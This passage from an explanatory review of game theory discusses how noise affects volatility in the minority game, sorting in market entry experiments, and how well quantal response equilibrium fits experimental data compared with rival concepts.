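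In simulations of 100 people with α = 0.1, volatility was higher without noise than with random choices. Raising the temperature brought volatility below the random level, where it stayed over a more than hundredfold range of temperatures. At α = 0.25, people already did better than random without noise, and noise helped them further. Above the critical value of α, noise brought no improvement. At very high temperatures, volatility seemed to return to the random level.

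### Does temperature only change the speed of learning?

Scores in this game are running totals that never fade, so low precision delays learning but does not cause a permanent rate of mistakes. Suppose one table earns 0.01 more per round than the other. At β = 1, a person uses the better table 95% of the time after about 300 rounds. At β = 0.01, reaching 95% takes about 30,000 rounds. Learners who instead average their payoffs keep making mistakes forever.

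Challet, Marsili and Zecchina (2000), in *Comment on: Thermal model for Adaptive Competition in a Market*, argued on these grounds that temperature mostly rescales time. They said that this is its only effect above the critical α. Below the critical α, the same is true only when the temperature exceeds a threshold, because learning becomes unstable at lower temperatures. They argued that volatility returned to its random level at high temperatures because the simulations were too short.

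Cavagna and colleagues conceded the last point in their *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"* (2000). At a high temperature T, a game with N people takes on the order of N × T rounds to settle. With 100 people and T = 100, that is 10,000 rounds, about as long as they had waited before measuring.

But they rejected the claim that behaviour doesn't depend on temperature. When α is below the critical value, any temperature above a threshold of about 1 eventually leads to lower volatility than no noise. They also objected that their critics had replaced each person's random choice with its average, as if people could blend their two strategies.

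*Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game* (Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington, 2000) explains the delay. At a high temperature, everyone initially chooses almost at random while their scores drift apart. Once the gaps between scores are about as large as the temperature, people behave as they would at a temperature of about 1.

The simulations also included people who are equally likely to use the lower-scoring strategy however far behind it is, as with uniform errors. These people don't become more reliable as the better strategy's lead grows, so strong noise keeps volatility near the random level permanently.

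Marsili and Challet, in *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*, largely reconciled the two sides. Their equations include the random fluctuations that Cavagna and colleagues had insisted on, but also confirm the method that Cavagna's critics used to calculate how often each person uses each strategy in the long run. Volatility rises with precision below the critical α, where people's fluctuations are correlated, but doesn't depend on precision above it, where they are independent. Yeung and Zhang's review reports the same conclusions, provided the game has had time to settle.

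| | Noise that depends on the gap in scores (logit) | Noise that ignores the size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| α below the critical value | Lowers volatility in the long run | Lowers volatility at first, then raises it towards the random level |
| α above the critical value | Has no lasting effect | Raises volatility |

For 101 people and ten signals (α = 0.1), Marsili and Challet's formulas give an average squared imbalance of about 45 when precision is very low, less than half the level expected if everyone tossed a coin. They estimate that overreaction begins at a precision of about 2.6 in this case, in their model's units. Kets describes noise as limiting overreaction, much as slower learning steadied the bar's customers.

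These results apply to people who start with equal scores for all their strategies. Garrahan and colleagues found that if scores initially differ by a moderate random amount, volatility stays below the random level for every α even without noise. People who already have different preferences are less likely to move together, so they have less need for noise.

### Allowing for one's own effect

Players in these models score the strategies they didn't use against the actual result, mistakenly ignoring how their own switch would have changed it.

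Suppose 101 people split 51 to 50. Someone on the larger side loses 1 and thinks they would have gained 1 on the other side. But if they had switched, the other side would have had 51 people and they would still have lost 1. With a split of 60 to 41, someone on the larger side thinks they would have gained 19 by switching, when they would have gained 17. Whatever the split, people overestimate the payoff from switching by 2.

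An error of 2 matters even in a large group, where the imbalance is usually much bigger. The imbalance keeps changing sign and partly averages out, while the error always favours whichever option the person didn't choose. Kets notes that the bias remains even as the number of players goes to infinity.

*Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* (Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, 2000) argues that the key difference between trial-and-error learners and players at a Nash equilibrium is that the learners ignore their own effect on the outcome. Learning by trial and error does not itself keep them from equilibrium. According to Kets, learners who account for their own effect reach a pure Nash equilibrium, in which the two sides differ by one person.

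It also helps if people partly correct their bias towards the strategies they didn't use by giving a small bonus to the one they did. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* describes an abrupt change in collective behaviour and a drastic fall in inefficiency as soon as people begin to allow for their own effect. Whether noise improves on deterministic choice therefore depends on whether people ignore that effect. More noise can't improve the outcome for players who have already reached a 51–50 split.

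In a QRE, people compare the payoffs they would actually get from each option. The minority game's usual learners ignore their own effect on the outcome, so they don't generally settle at a QRE. Non-buyers in the buying model make the same error, because they record the payoff from buying at the current fraction of buyers without adding themselves. With 1,000 people and j = −4, this overstates the payoff they would get from buying by only 0.004, but the error can be large in small groups.

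### Sorting into entrants and non-entrants

In *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, Duffy and Hopkins (2004) studied a market entry game with six players and a capacity of 2.1. A player who stays out earns $8. A single entrant earns $10.20, two entrants earn $8.20 each and three earn $6.20 each.

In a pure equilibrium, exactly two people enter. A third person who ignored their own effect on the payoff would expect to earn $8.20 by entering, but would get $6.20. There is also a symmetric mixed equilibrium in which everyone enters 22% of the time and earns $8 on average. In many other equilibria, some people randomize and others don't.

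Duffy and Hopkins show that learning leads people away from the mixed equilibria. Suppose one person starts entering 32% of the time while the others stay at 22%. Entering now pays each of the others $0.20 less than staying out, so they enter less often. This makes entry more attractive to the first person, and the difference in entry rates grows. But if everyone enters more often, entry pays less and they all cut back. The average number of entrants can therefore settle near its equilibrium level well before individuals settle into different roles.

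They prove that two kinds of learners eventually sort themselves in this way, except at special values of the capacity:

- People who learn only from the payoffs they receive, and choose each option in proportion to its accumulated payoff, converge to a pure Nash equilibrium.
- People who learn from forgone payoffs as well, and use the logit rule, converge to a QRE near a pure Nash equilibrium if their precision is high enough.

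For the logit learners in this game, a small difference between people's entry rates grows only if β is above about 2.6, with payoffs measured in dollars. At lower values, noise pulls everyone back towards the same entry rate.

Earlier experiments had found that the average number of entrants was close to equilibrium but that individuals did not behave as any Nash equilibrium predicts. Duffy and Hopkins suspected that these experiments were too short or changed the capacity too often. They had groups of six students play the same game for 100 rounds, with three groups in each of three treatments. The table shows how concentrated entry was in the last ten rounds, using a Gini coefficient that would be 0 if everybody entered equally often and 0.67 if the same two people made all the entries.

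| What players learned after each round | Concentration of entry |
|---|---|
| Only their own payoff | 0.62 |
| Also how many people entered | 0.50 |
| Also who entered | 0.65 |

Players in the first treatment did not know the payoff rule or that they were playing with other people. They still moved towards sorting, but only near the end. When players could see who had entered, two of the three groups reached a pure equilibrium and stayed there, one from round 54 and the other from round 85. The third group stayed in one for only seven rounds.

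At first, entry rates in all three treatments were further from a pure equilibrium than from the mixed ones. By the last ten rounds, they were closest to a pure equilibrium on average. This comparison somewhat favours the pure equilibria, because Duffy and Hopkins chose the one that best matched each group's final rounds, while there is only one symmetric mixed equilibrium. The groups that reached exact coordination are more convincing evidence for the pure equilibria.

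Neither learning model explains why it helps to know who entered, since only the number of entrants affects payoffs. Players may be trying to establish a reputation for always entering. In the group that settled first, three people competed for the two places, and their average payoff fell to $6.20 over ten rounds before one of them gave up. Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear cases, and with three groups per treatment it is hard to say how general the effect is.

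### Different learning rules lead to different outcomes

Not every learning rule guarantees sorting. In *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, Kets and Voorneveld (2007) compare several rules in the minority game, all with players who allow for their own effect on the outcome.

| Learning rule | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Replicator dynamic: an option's share grows if it pays more than average | Everyone, or everyone but one person, sticks to one side |
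| Logit choice based on average past play | A logit QRE |
| Best reply to the last round only | Everyone switches sides together forever, unless play starts at a pure equilibrium |
| Best reply to any belief consistent with recent play | Everyone keeps using both sides |
| The same, but people keep their last choice if it is still a best reply | A pure equilibrium, if they remember at least two rounds |

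The last two rules differ only in how people break ties, but a little inertia is enough to make people sort. Once 51 people are on one side and 50 on the other, those on the larger side are indifferent between staying and switching, so with inertia they stay and the split lasts.

People's memory of two rounds also matters. Suppose everyone has just crowded onto one side after a round in which most were on the other. Some may expect the latest round to repeat and others the one before, so they respond differently. If they remembered only the latest round, they would all have the same reason to leave the crowded side.

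Kets and Voorneveld studied logit learners in a three-player game. As precision rises without limit, a QRE can approach three kinds of Nash equilibrium: a pure one, one where two people take opposite sides while the third tosses a coin, and one where all three toss coins.

When precision (β) is high, learners are unlikely to stay at the equilibrium where everyone tosses a coin, because small differences between people grow. In Kets and Voorneveld's units, this happens once β exceeds 4. At β = 8, there is a QRE in which one person picks the first side 98% of the time, another picks it 2% of the time and the third picks each side half the time. The average squared imbalance is then about 1.2, compared with 3 if everyone tosses a coin.

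In most congestion experiments, people do not sort themselves this neatly. Kets reports that average behaviour usually comes close to equilibrium while individuals keep switching. She argues that the original minority game model, in which players follow strategy tables and ignore their own effect on the outcome, explains this better than standard learning models do. However, the experimenters could not always identify the rules people followed. In the route-choice experiment, they could not classify 42% of the participants.

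### When noise raises the group's payoff

Duffy and Hopkins' entry game can also show how noise affects payoffs once people's behavior has settled. The table gives the group's average gain per round compared with everybody staying out. For β = 10, the table uses a QRE near a pure equilibrium.

| Precision β | Entry rates | Group's gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone 50% | −$8.40 |
| 2 | Everyone 27% | −$0.81 |
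| 10 | Two people 95%, the others almost never | $0.57 |
| Infinite | Two people always, the others never | $0.40 |

A moderate amount of noise leaves the group better off than the pure Nash equilibrium does, because two people enter in that equilibrium and the group would earn the most, $2.20, if only one person entered. When one of the two regular entrants stays out by mistake, that person gives up $0.20 and the other gains $2.

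If a third person enters by mistake, that person loses $1.80 and each regular entrant loses $2. Logit players rarely make this mistake because it is expensive. Most of their mistakes are cheap and help somebody else. If all six people instead made mistakes 5% of the time whatever the cost, the group would lose $0.57 a round, and the regular entrants would do slightly better by staying out.

In the entry game, payoff-sensitive noise therefore helps the group only while it is weak enough for people to stay sorted. At β = 2 they no longer do, and the group does worse than if nobody entered. In the minority game, noise helps when people would otherwise react together, which happens when they have too few distinct strategies, start with similar scores and ignore their own effect. Even then, the benefit may take a long time to appear. With 101 people at a temperature of 100, play would look almost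 random for the first few hundred rounds.

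## What experiments show about people's mistakes

In the market entry game, logit mistakes could help the group, but mistakes hurt it if large ones were as likely as small ones. To find out which kind people make, an experimenter has to know what the best choice would have been, which is difficult if people have different expectations about one another. Two teams of researchers therefore told participants what others had just done and counted any choice that was not the best response to the last round as a deviation.

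### Are costly mistakes rarer?

*A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* found that larger losses made deviations rarer. Mäs and Helbing (2020) report on the experiments behind it in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*. Groups of 20 people sat at computers linked in a circle, so each person had four neighbours. In each of 150 rounds, everyone chose red or blue. They earned one unit for every neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus if they chose their own favourite. Half the group had red as their favourite and half had blue. People saw only their neighbours' last choices and didn't know their neighbours' favourites.

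Across 260 participants, 96% of choices were best responses. The deviations fitted a logit rule with a precision of 1.5. At that precision, people choose the worse option 18% of the time when its payoff is one unit lower, but about 1% when it is three units lower. The two rates would be equal if errors were uniform, and both would be zero under the sign rule.

Only 4% of choices were deviations, but they changed the outcomes for whole groups. In the first study, two of each person's neighbours shared their favourite colour and two did not. If everyone starts with their favourite, nobody has a reason to switch, so sign-rule players never would. But with a bonus of one unit, a deviation lowers a player's payoff by only one unit. If two people close together deviate, each can give the other a reason to keep the new colour, and their neighbours then follow until the whole circle agrees. All three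 groups with this bonus soon settled on a single colour.

With a bonus of three units, a player who deviates loses three units, and the deviation doesn't spread. All three groups with that bonus stayed mixed. The logit model predicted both outcomes, while the sign rule predicted only the second. But uniform errors could start the same kind of cascade, so the group outcomes support noise in general more than logit in particular. The evidence for logit comes from the individual choices.

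In the second study, each person's neighbours all had the opposite favourite. If everyone begins with their favourite, the best response is to switch, so they all switch at once and, like the fast learners in the crowded bar, keep switching together. With the smaller bonus, the logit model predicted that this would continue throughout the experiment. The real groups quickly stopped and agreed on a colour. Mäs and Helbing had expected this, because people could see that their neighbours were not going to repeat their last choice. A model can therefore describe 96% of choices correctly and still wrongly predict what the group does, if the other 4% are deliberate.

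In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) found more evidence of deliberate deviations. They had 12 groups of 20 students choose between two options, a and b, for 200 rounds. Everybody gained by matching others, but some members of each group preferred to match on a and the rest on b. After each round, the students saw how many people had chosen each option.

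In Lim and Neary's experiment, about 92% of choices were best responses. The logit rule predicts fewer deviations when the best response pays more, and more deviations when the alternative pays more. The combined data showed the first effect but not the second, and no single session clearly showed both.

This test is not decisive. For someone who prefers a, both payoffs depend on how many others choose a, so one always falls when the other rises. Separating their effects requires comparing people with different preferences, or periods when different options were best, and people might behave differently in these cases for other reasons. Also, the first effect was clear in only one of the three versions of the game.

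Repeated deviations are harder to reconcile with the logit rule. People who had deviated in one round deviated again in the next about half the time, while people who had just made a best response deviated 3–4% of the time. If people drew a fresh error each round, a past deviation would affect their next choice only by changing payoffs. In surveys after the experiment, some participants said they had deviated to show others that they were unhappy with the current outcome.

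Most deviations were also toward the action the person preferred. In the first version of the game, when a was the best response for everyone, people who preferred b deviated 21% of the time and people who preferred a only 2% of the time. Logit can explain part of this gap, because when everybody else chooses a, deviating lowers the payoff by 0.33 for people who prefer b and by 0.57 for people who prefer a. But a precision that produces a 21% error rate among people who prefer b would produce about 9% among people who prefer a, four times the rate Lim and Neary observed.

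Their participants knew both sets of payoffs, so they knew that some others also wanted to change the outcome. Mäs and Helbing's participants did not know this, which may be why the logit rule described them better. Even so, a few kept choosing their favourite colour when it was clearly not the best response.

### Is average play close to a QRE?

The largest comparison of QRE with rival theories uses games similar to the lopsided version of matching pennies. In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, Selten and Chmura (2008) had 864 students each play one of 12 such games for 200 rounds. The students played in 108 separate groups of eight, and opponents changed at random within each group. Everyone knew the payoffs and saw their opponent's choice after each round.

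Selten and Chmura compared the frequencies in each group with Nash equilibrium, logit QRE and three other concepts:

- In an action-sampling equilibrium, players recall seven choices by their opponents and choose the best response to that sample.
- In a payoff-sampling equilibrium, players recall six payoffs from each of their own options and choose the option with the higher total.
- In an impulse balance equilibrium, players feel a pull towards the other option whenever it would have paid more. They choose frequencies at which the expected pulls in the two directions are equal, with losses counting double.

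Each concept predicts how often the first player chooses Up and how often the second chooses Left. The score is the squared distance between these predictions and a group's actual frequencies, averaged over groups and then over games. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a typical distance of 10 percentage points.

| Concept | Original score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.032 |
| Logit QRE | 0.028 |
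| Action-sampling equilibrium | 0.012 |
| Payoff-sampling equilibrium | 0.010 |
| Impulse balance equilibrium | 0.010 |

No concept could score below 0.006, because groups that played the same game differed from one another by that much.

These results made QRE look only slightly better than Nash equilibrium, but they contained errors. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) reanalysed the data in a comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, and found that Nash clearly fits worst, while the other four concepts fit about equally well.

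The original QRE predictions imply a precision of almost 9, so high that they nearly coincide with Nash equilibrium. Solving the QRE equations for all 12 games with a precision of 1 instead lowers the score from 0.028 to about 0.011, close to the scores of the three newer concepts. The next table shows the difference in the first game.

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 8% | 69% |
| Nash equilibrium | 9% | 91% |
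| QRE as originally reported | 7% | 88% |
| QRE with β = 1 | 4% | 63% |

Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) replied in a paper also called *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*. They accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four concepts are equally good. In their new tests, both sampling concepts still fit significantly better than QRE over all games, and no comparison with the three newer concepts favoured QRE. Impulse balance beat QRE only in the games where the two players' payoffs do not add up to a constant.

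The two sides also disagree about why impulse balance does well. Brunner and colleagues found that, in earlier experiments, QRE and the sampling concepts do better than impulse balance if they, like impulse balance, give extra weight to losses. Selten and colleagues reply that this result comes from a single game. In their own data, extra weight on losses makes Nash equilibrium and both sampling concepts fit worse, and doesn't significantly change how well QRE fits overall.

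Impulse balance has the advantage of having no parameter to fit. Researchers chose the precision of QRE and the sample sizes of the other two concepts using the same data they were trying to explain. If all four fit about equally well, impulse balance is the only one that did so without being adjusted to the data.

Another test, which depends less on the exact scores, is to check the data for the own-payoff effect that QRE predicts and Nash equilibrium rules out. Some pairs of games give the first player the same incentives, but one game in each pair makes Left more attractive to the second player. The table shows how often people chose Left in each pair.

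| Games | Nash equilibrium | QRE, β = 1 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 91%, 91% | 63%, 76% | 69%, 79% |
| 7 and 9 | 91%, 91% | 63%, 76% | 56%, 83% |
| 2 and 5 | 73%, 73% | 57%, 65% | 53%, 66% |
| 8 and 11 | 73%, 73% | 57%, 65% | 59%, 65% |

People chose Left more often in all four comparisons when it became more attractive. The evidence for the first player is weaker. When Up became slightly more attractive, its frequency rose from 29% to 33% in one pair of games but fell from 37% to 33% in another. QRE predicts a rise of only about three points, so differences between groups could easily hide it.

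All three newer concepts also predict that Left becomes more common. The own-payoff effect is therefore good evidence against Nash equilibrium but only weak evidence that QRE is the right alternative.

### Is one precision enough?

Selten and Chmura used one precision for all 12 games. They say that other studies report much better fits for QRE because they estimate a new precision for each game. They argue that choosing a parameter separately for every game "does half the job" when there are only two frequencies to predict.

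The best-fitting precision varies a lot. *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (Park, Certorio and colleagues, 2024) reports that McKelvey and Palfrey had already found this when they compared QRE with Nash equilibrium across experiments, although QRE predicted better throughout. Brunner and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0 to 3.62. Some of this variation may come from the units of payoff. But action-sampling equilibrium, one of QRE's rivals, also has an unstable parameter. Its best-fitting sample size ranged from 1 to 12, and sample sizes don't depend on payoff units.

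Multiplying every payoff by the same number can test whether precision is constant. This leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, but in a logit QRE it has the same effect as multiplying β by that number. In the lopsided matching pennies game with β = 0.5, multiplying all payoffs by four should reduce the frequency of Left from 46% to 29%. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested predictions of this kind in 2000 and found little support for them.

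Stakes do seem to matter in some other games. In the centipede game, usually fewer than 10% of first movers leave at the first opportunity. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment in which players could earn thousands of dollars and tended to leave sooner, although leaving immediately was still not the norm.

The scaling prediction might fail because people judge a payoff relative to the others they have seen. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, tested a model in which people use limited mental resources efficiently, so their behaviour depends on the range of games they expect to face. Participants coordinated more often when the experimenters drew payoffs from a narrower range. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to this kind of cognitive noise.

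A logit QRE with a fixed precision cannot explain an effect of payoff range, because its prediction for a game does not depend on what other games people have played. If people become more precise when payoffs are closer together, multiplying all payoffs by four might change their choices little once they are used to the new range.

Assuming a constant precision has had some success in predicting behavior in a team project where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Raising the cost of effort does not change the set of Nash equilibria, but people in experiments worked less when it rose, as the logit equilibrium predicts. The experimenters also used noise estimates from groups of two to predict the behavior of new groups of three. Average effort in the final rounds was consistent with the logit equilibrium.

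Experience also seems to make people more precise. Lim and Neary's participants deviated less as the experiment went on. The decline remained after Lim and Neary controlled for payoffs, and it was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 sessions. The control was needed because deviating lowers a person's payoff more once most people have coordinated, so people could deviate less without becoming more precise. Some of the decline may have come from people giving up on changing the outcome instead of making fewer mistakes.

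In Selten and Chmura's original analysis, QRE and Nash equilibrium both fit the second hundred rounds better than the first. This suggests people were still adjusting after 100 rounds, though not necessarily becoming more precise.

### Noisy choices or wrong beliefs?

QRE assumes that people make mistakes in their choices but have correct beliefs about how others will play. The centipede experiment in which most first movers ended the game too early suggests that people's beliefs can be wrong too. If so, an economist who assumes correct beliefs may mistake errors in people's beliefs for errors in their choices.

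Action-sampling equilibrium can resemble a QRE even though its players make no mistakes given their beliefs. They always choose the best response to the seven observations they remember, as under the sign rule, but seven are too few to give them an accurate belief. In the lopsided matching pennies game, they choose Up 61% of the time and Left 27% of the time. Both frequencies are above the Nash equilibrium values of 50% and 20%, as they are in a QRE.

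The two explanations differ in what they predict about stakes. Multiplying all payoffs by four doesn't change the best response to any sample, so action-sampling players behave as before. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's results therefore fit noisy beliefs better than logit choice with a constant precision.

However, noisy beliefs can't easily explain every deviation. Lim and Neary told participants exactly how many people had chosen each option in the previous round, and about 8% of choices were still not best responses to those numbers. Participants may have expected others to change their choices, but in that case the problem was how they predicted the next round, since they already knew what had happened in the last one.

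Jacob Goeree, one of the main developers of QRE, and Philippos Louis proposed a more flexible concept, M equilibrium, in 2018. It requires that people choose options more often if they believe those options pay more, and that their beliefs rank the options in the same order as the true expected payoffs do. The beliefs can otherwise be wrong, and they can differ from person to person.

In the lopsided matching pennies game, Up pays more than Down whenever Column chooses Left more than 20% of the time. Suppose Column chooses Left 30% of the time but Row believes the figure is 80%. Row greatly overestimates the gain from Up but is right that Up is better, so an M equilibrium allows this belief. It would not allow a belief of 10%, because Row would then wrongly think Down is better.

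M equilibrium has no precision parameter and predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single point. In this game, it allows exactly the same outcomes as regular QRE. An experimenter therefore can't tell from choice frequencies whether people's beliefs are correct on average or only good enough to identify the better option, and would have to ask people what they expect others to do.

Goeree and colleagues defend the assumption that people have correct beliefs about one another. They argue that behavior can depart far from Nash equilibrium even when people aren't badly wrong about one another, because small mistakes can build on each other, as in the traveler's dilemma. Assuming correct beliefs also limits what a model can explain, which matters because critics already consider the theory too flexible.

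This defence works best for experienced players, who have had time to correct their expectations. It is less convincing in the first rounds of a game, or in games like centipede, where people who leave early don't find out what would have happened later.

### What averages hide

A good fit to average choices doesn't mean that people behave as the fitted model describes, and Selten and Chmura don't claim that it does for the concepts they compare. They assume that their participants' learning processes were complicated and varied from person to person, and they say that the data don't show convergence to any particular concept.

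The differences between groups support their caution. If all four players in a role had independently chosen Up or Left with the same fixed probability for 200 rounds, groups playing the same game would have had almost identical frequencies. The actual variance between groups was more than ten times what this would produce. Perhaps some people had lasting preferences for one option, or groups drifted slowly as they learned. Either would leave the average over many groups close to an equilibrium.

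The four concepts that fit well also correspond to different ways of learning. People could reach a QRE or a payoff-sampling equilibrium by keeping track of their own payoffs. They would probably need to know the payoff table and see their opponents' choices to reach the other two. Selten and Chmura's participants had all of this information, so the experiment can't show which parts they used. Duffy and Hopkins' market entry experiment is a more direct test because it varied what players could see.

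Average behaviour can sometimes indicate whether people's choices have settled. In *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2020) studied a market whose only Nash equilibrium has a range of prices. Learning models predict that this equilibrium is stable for one set of parameters and unstable for another. The overall distribution of prices was close to the Nash equilibrium in the stable case, but was skewed towards higher prices in the unstable case. Because this skew could have other causes, Cason and colleagues defined price cycles by how the median and spread of prices changed over time.
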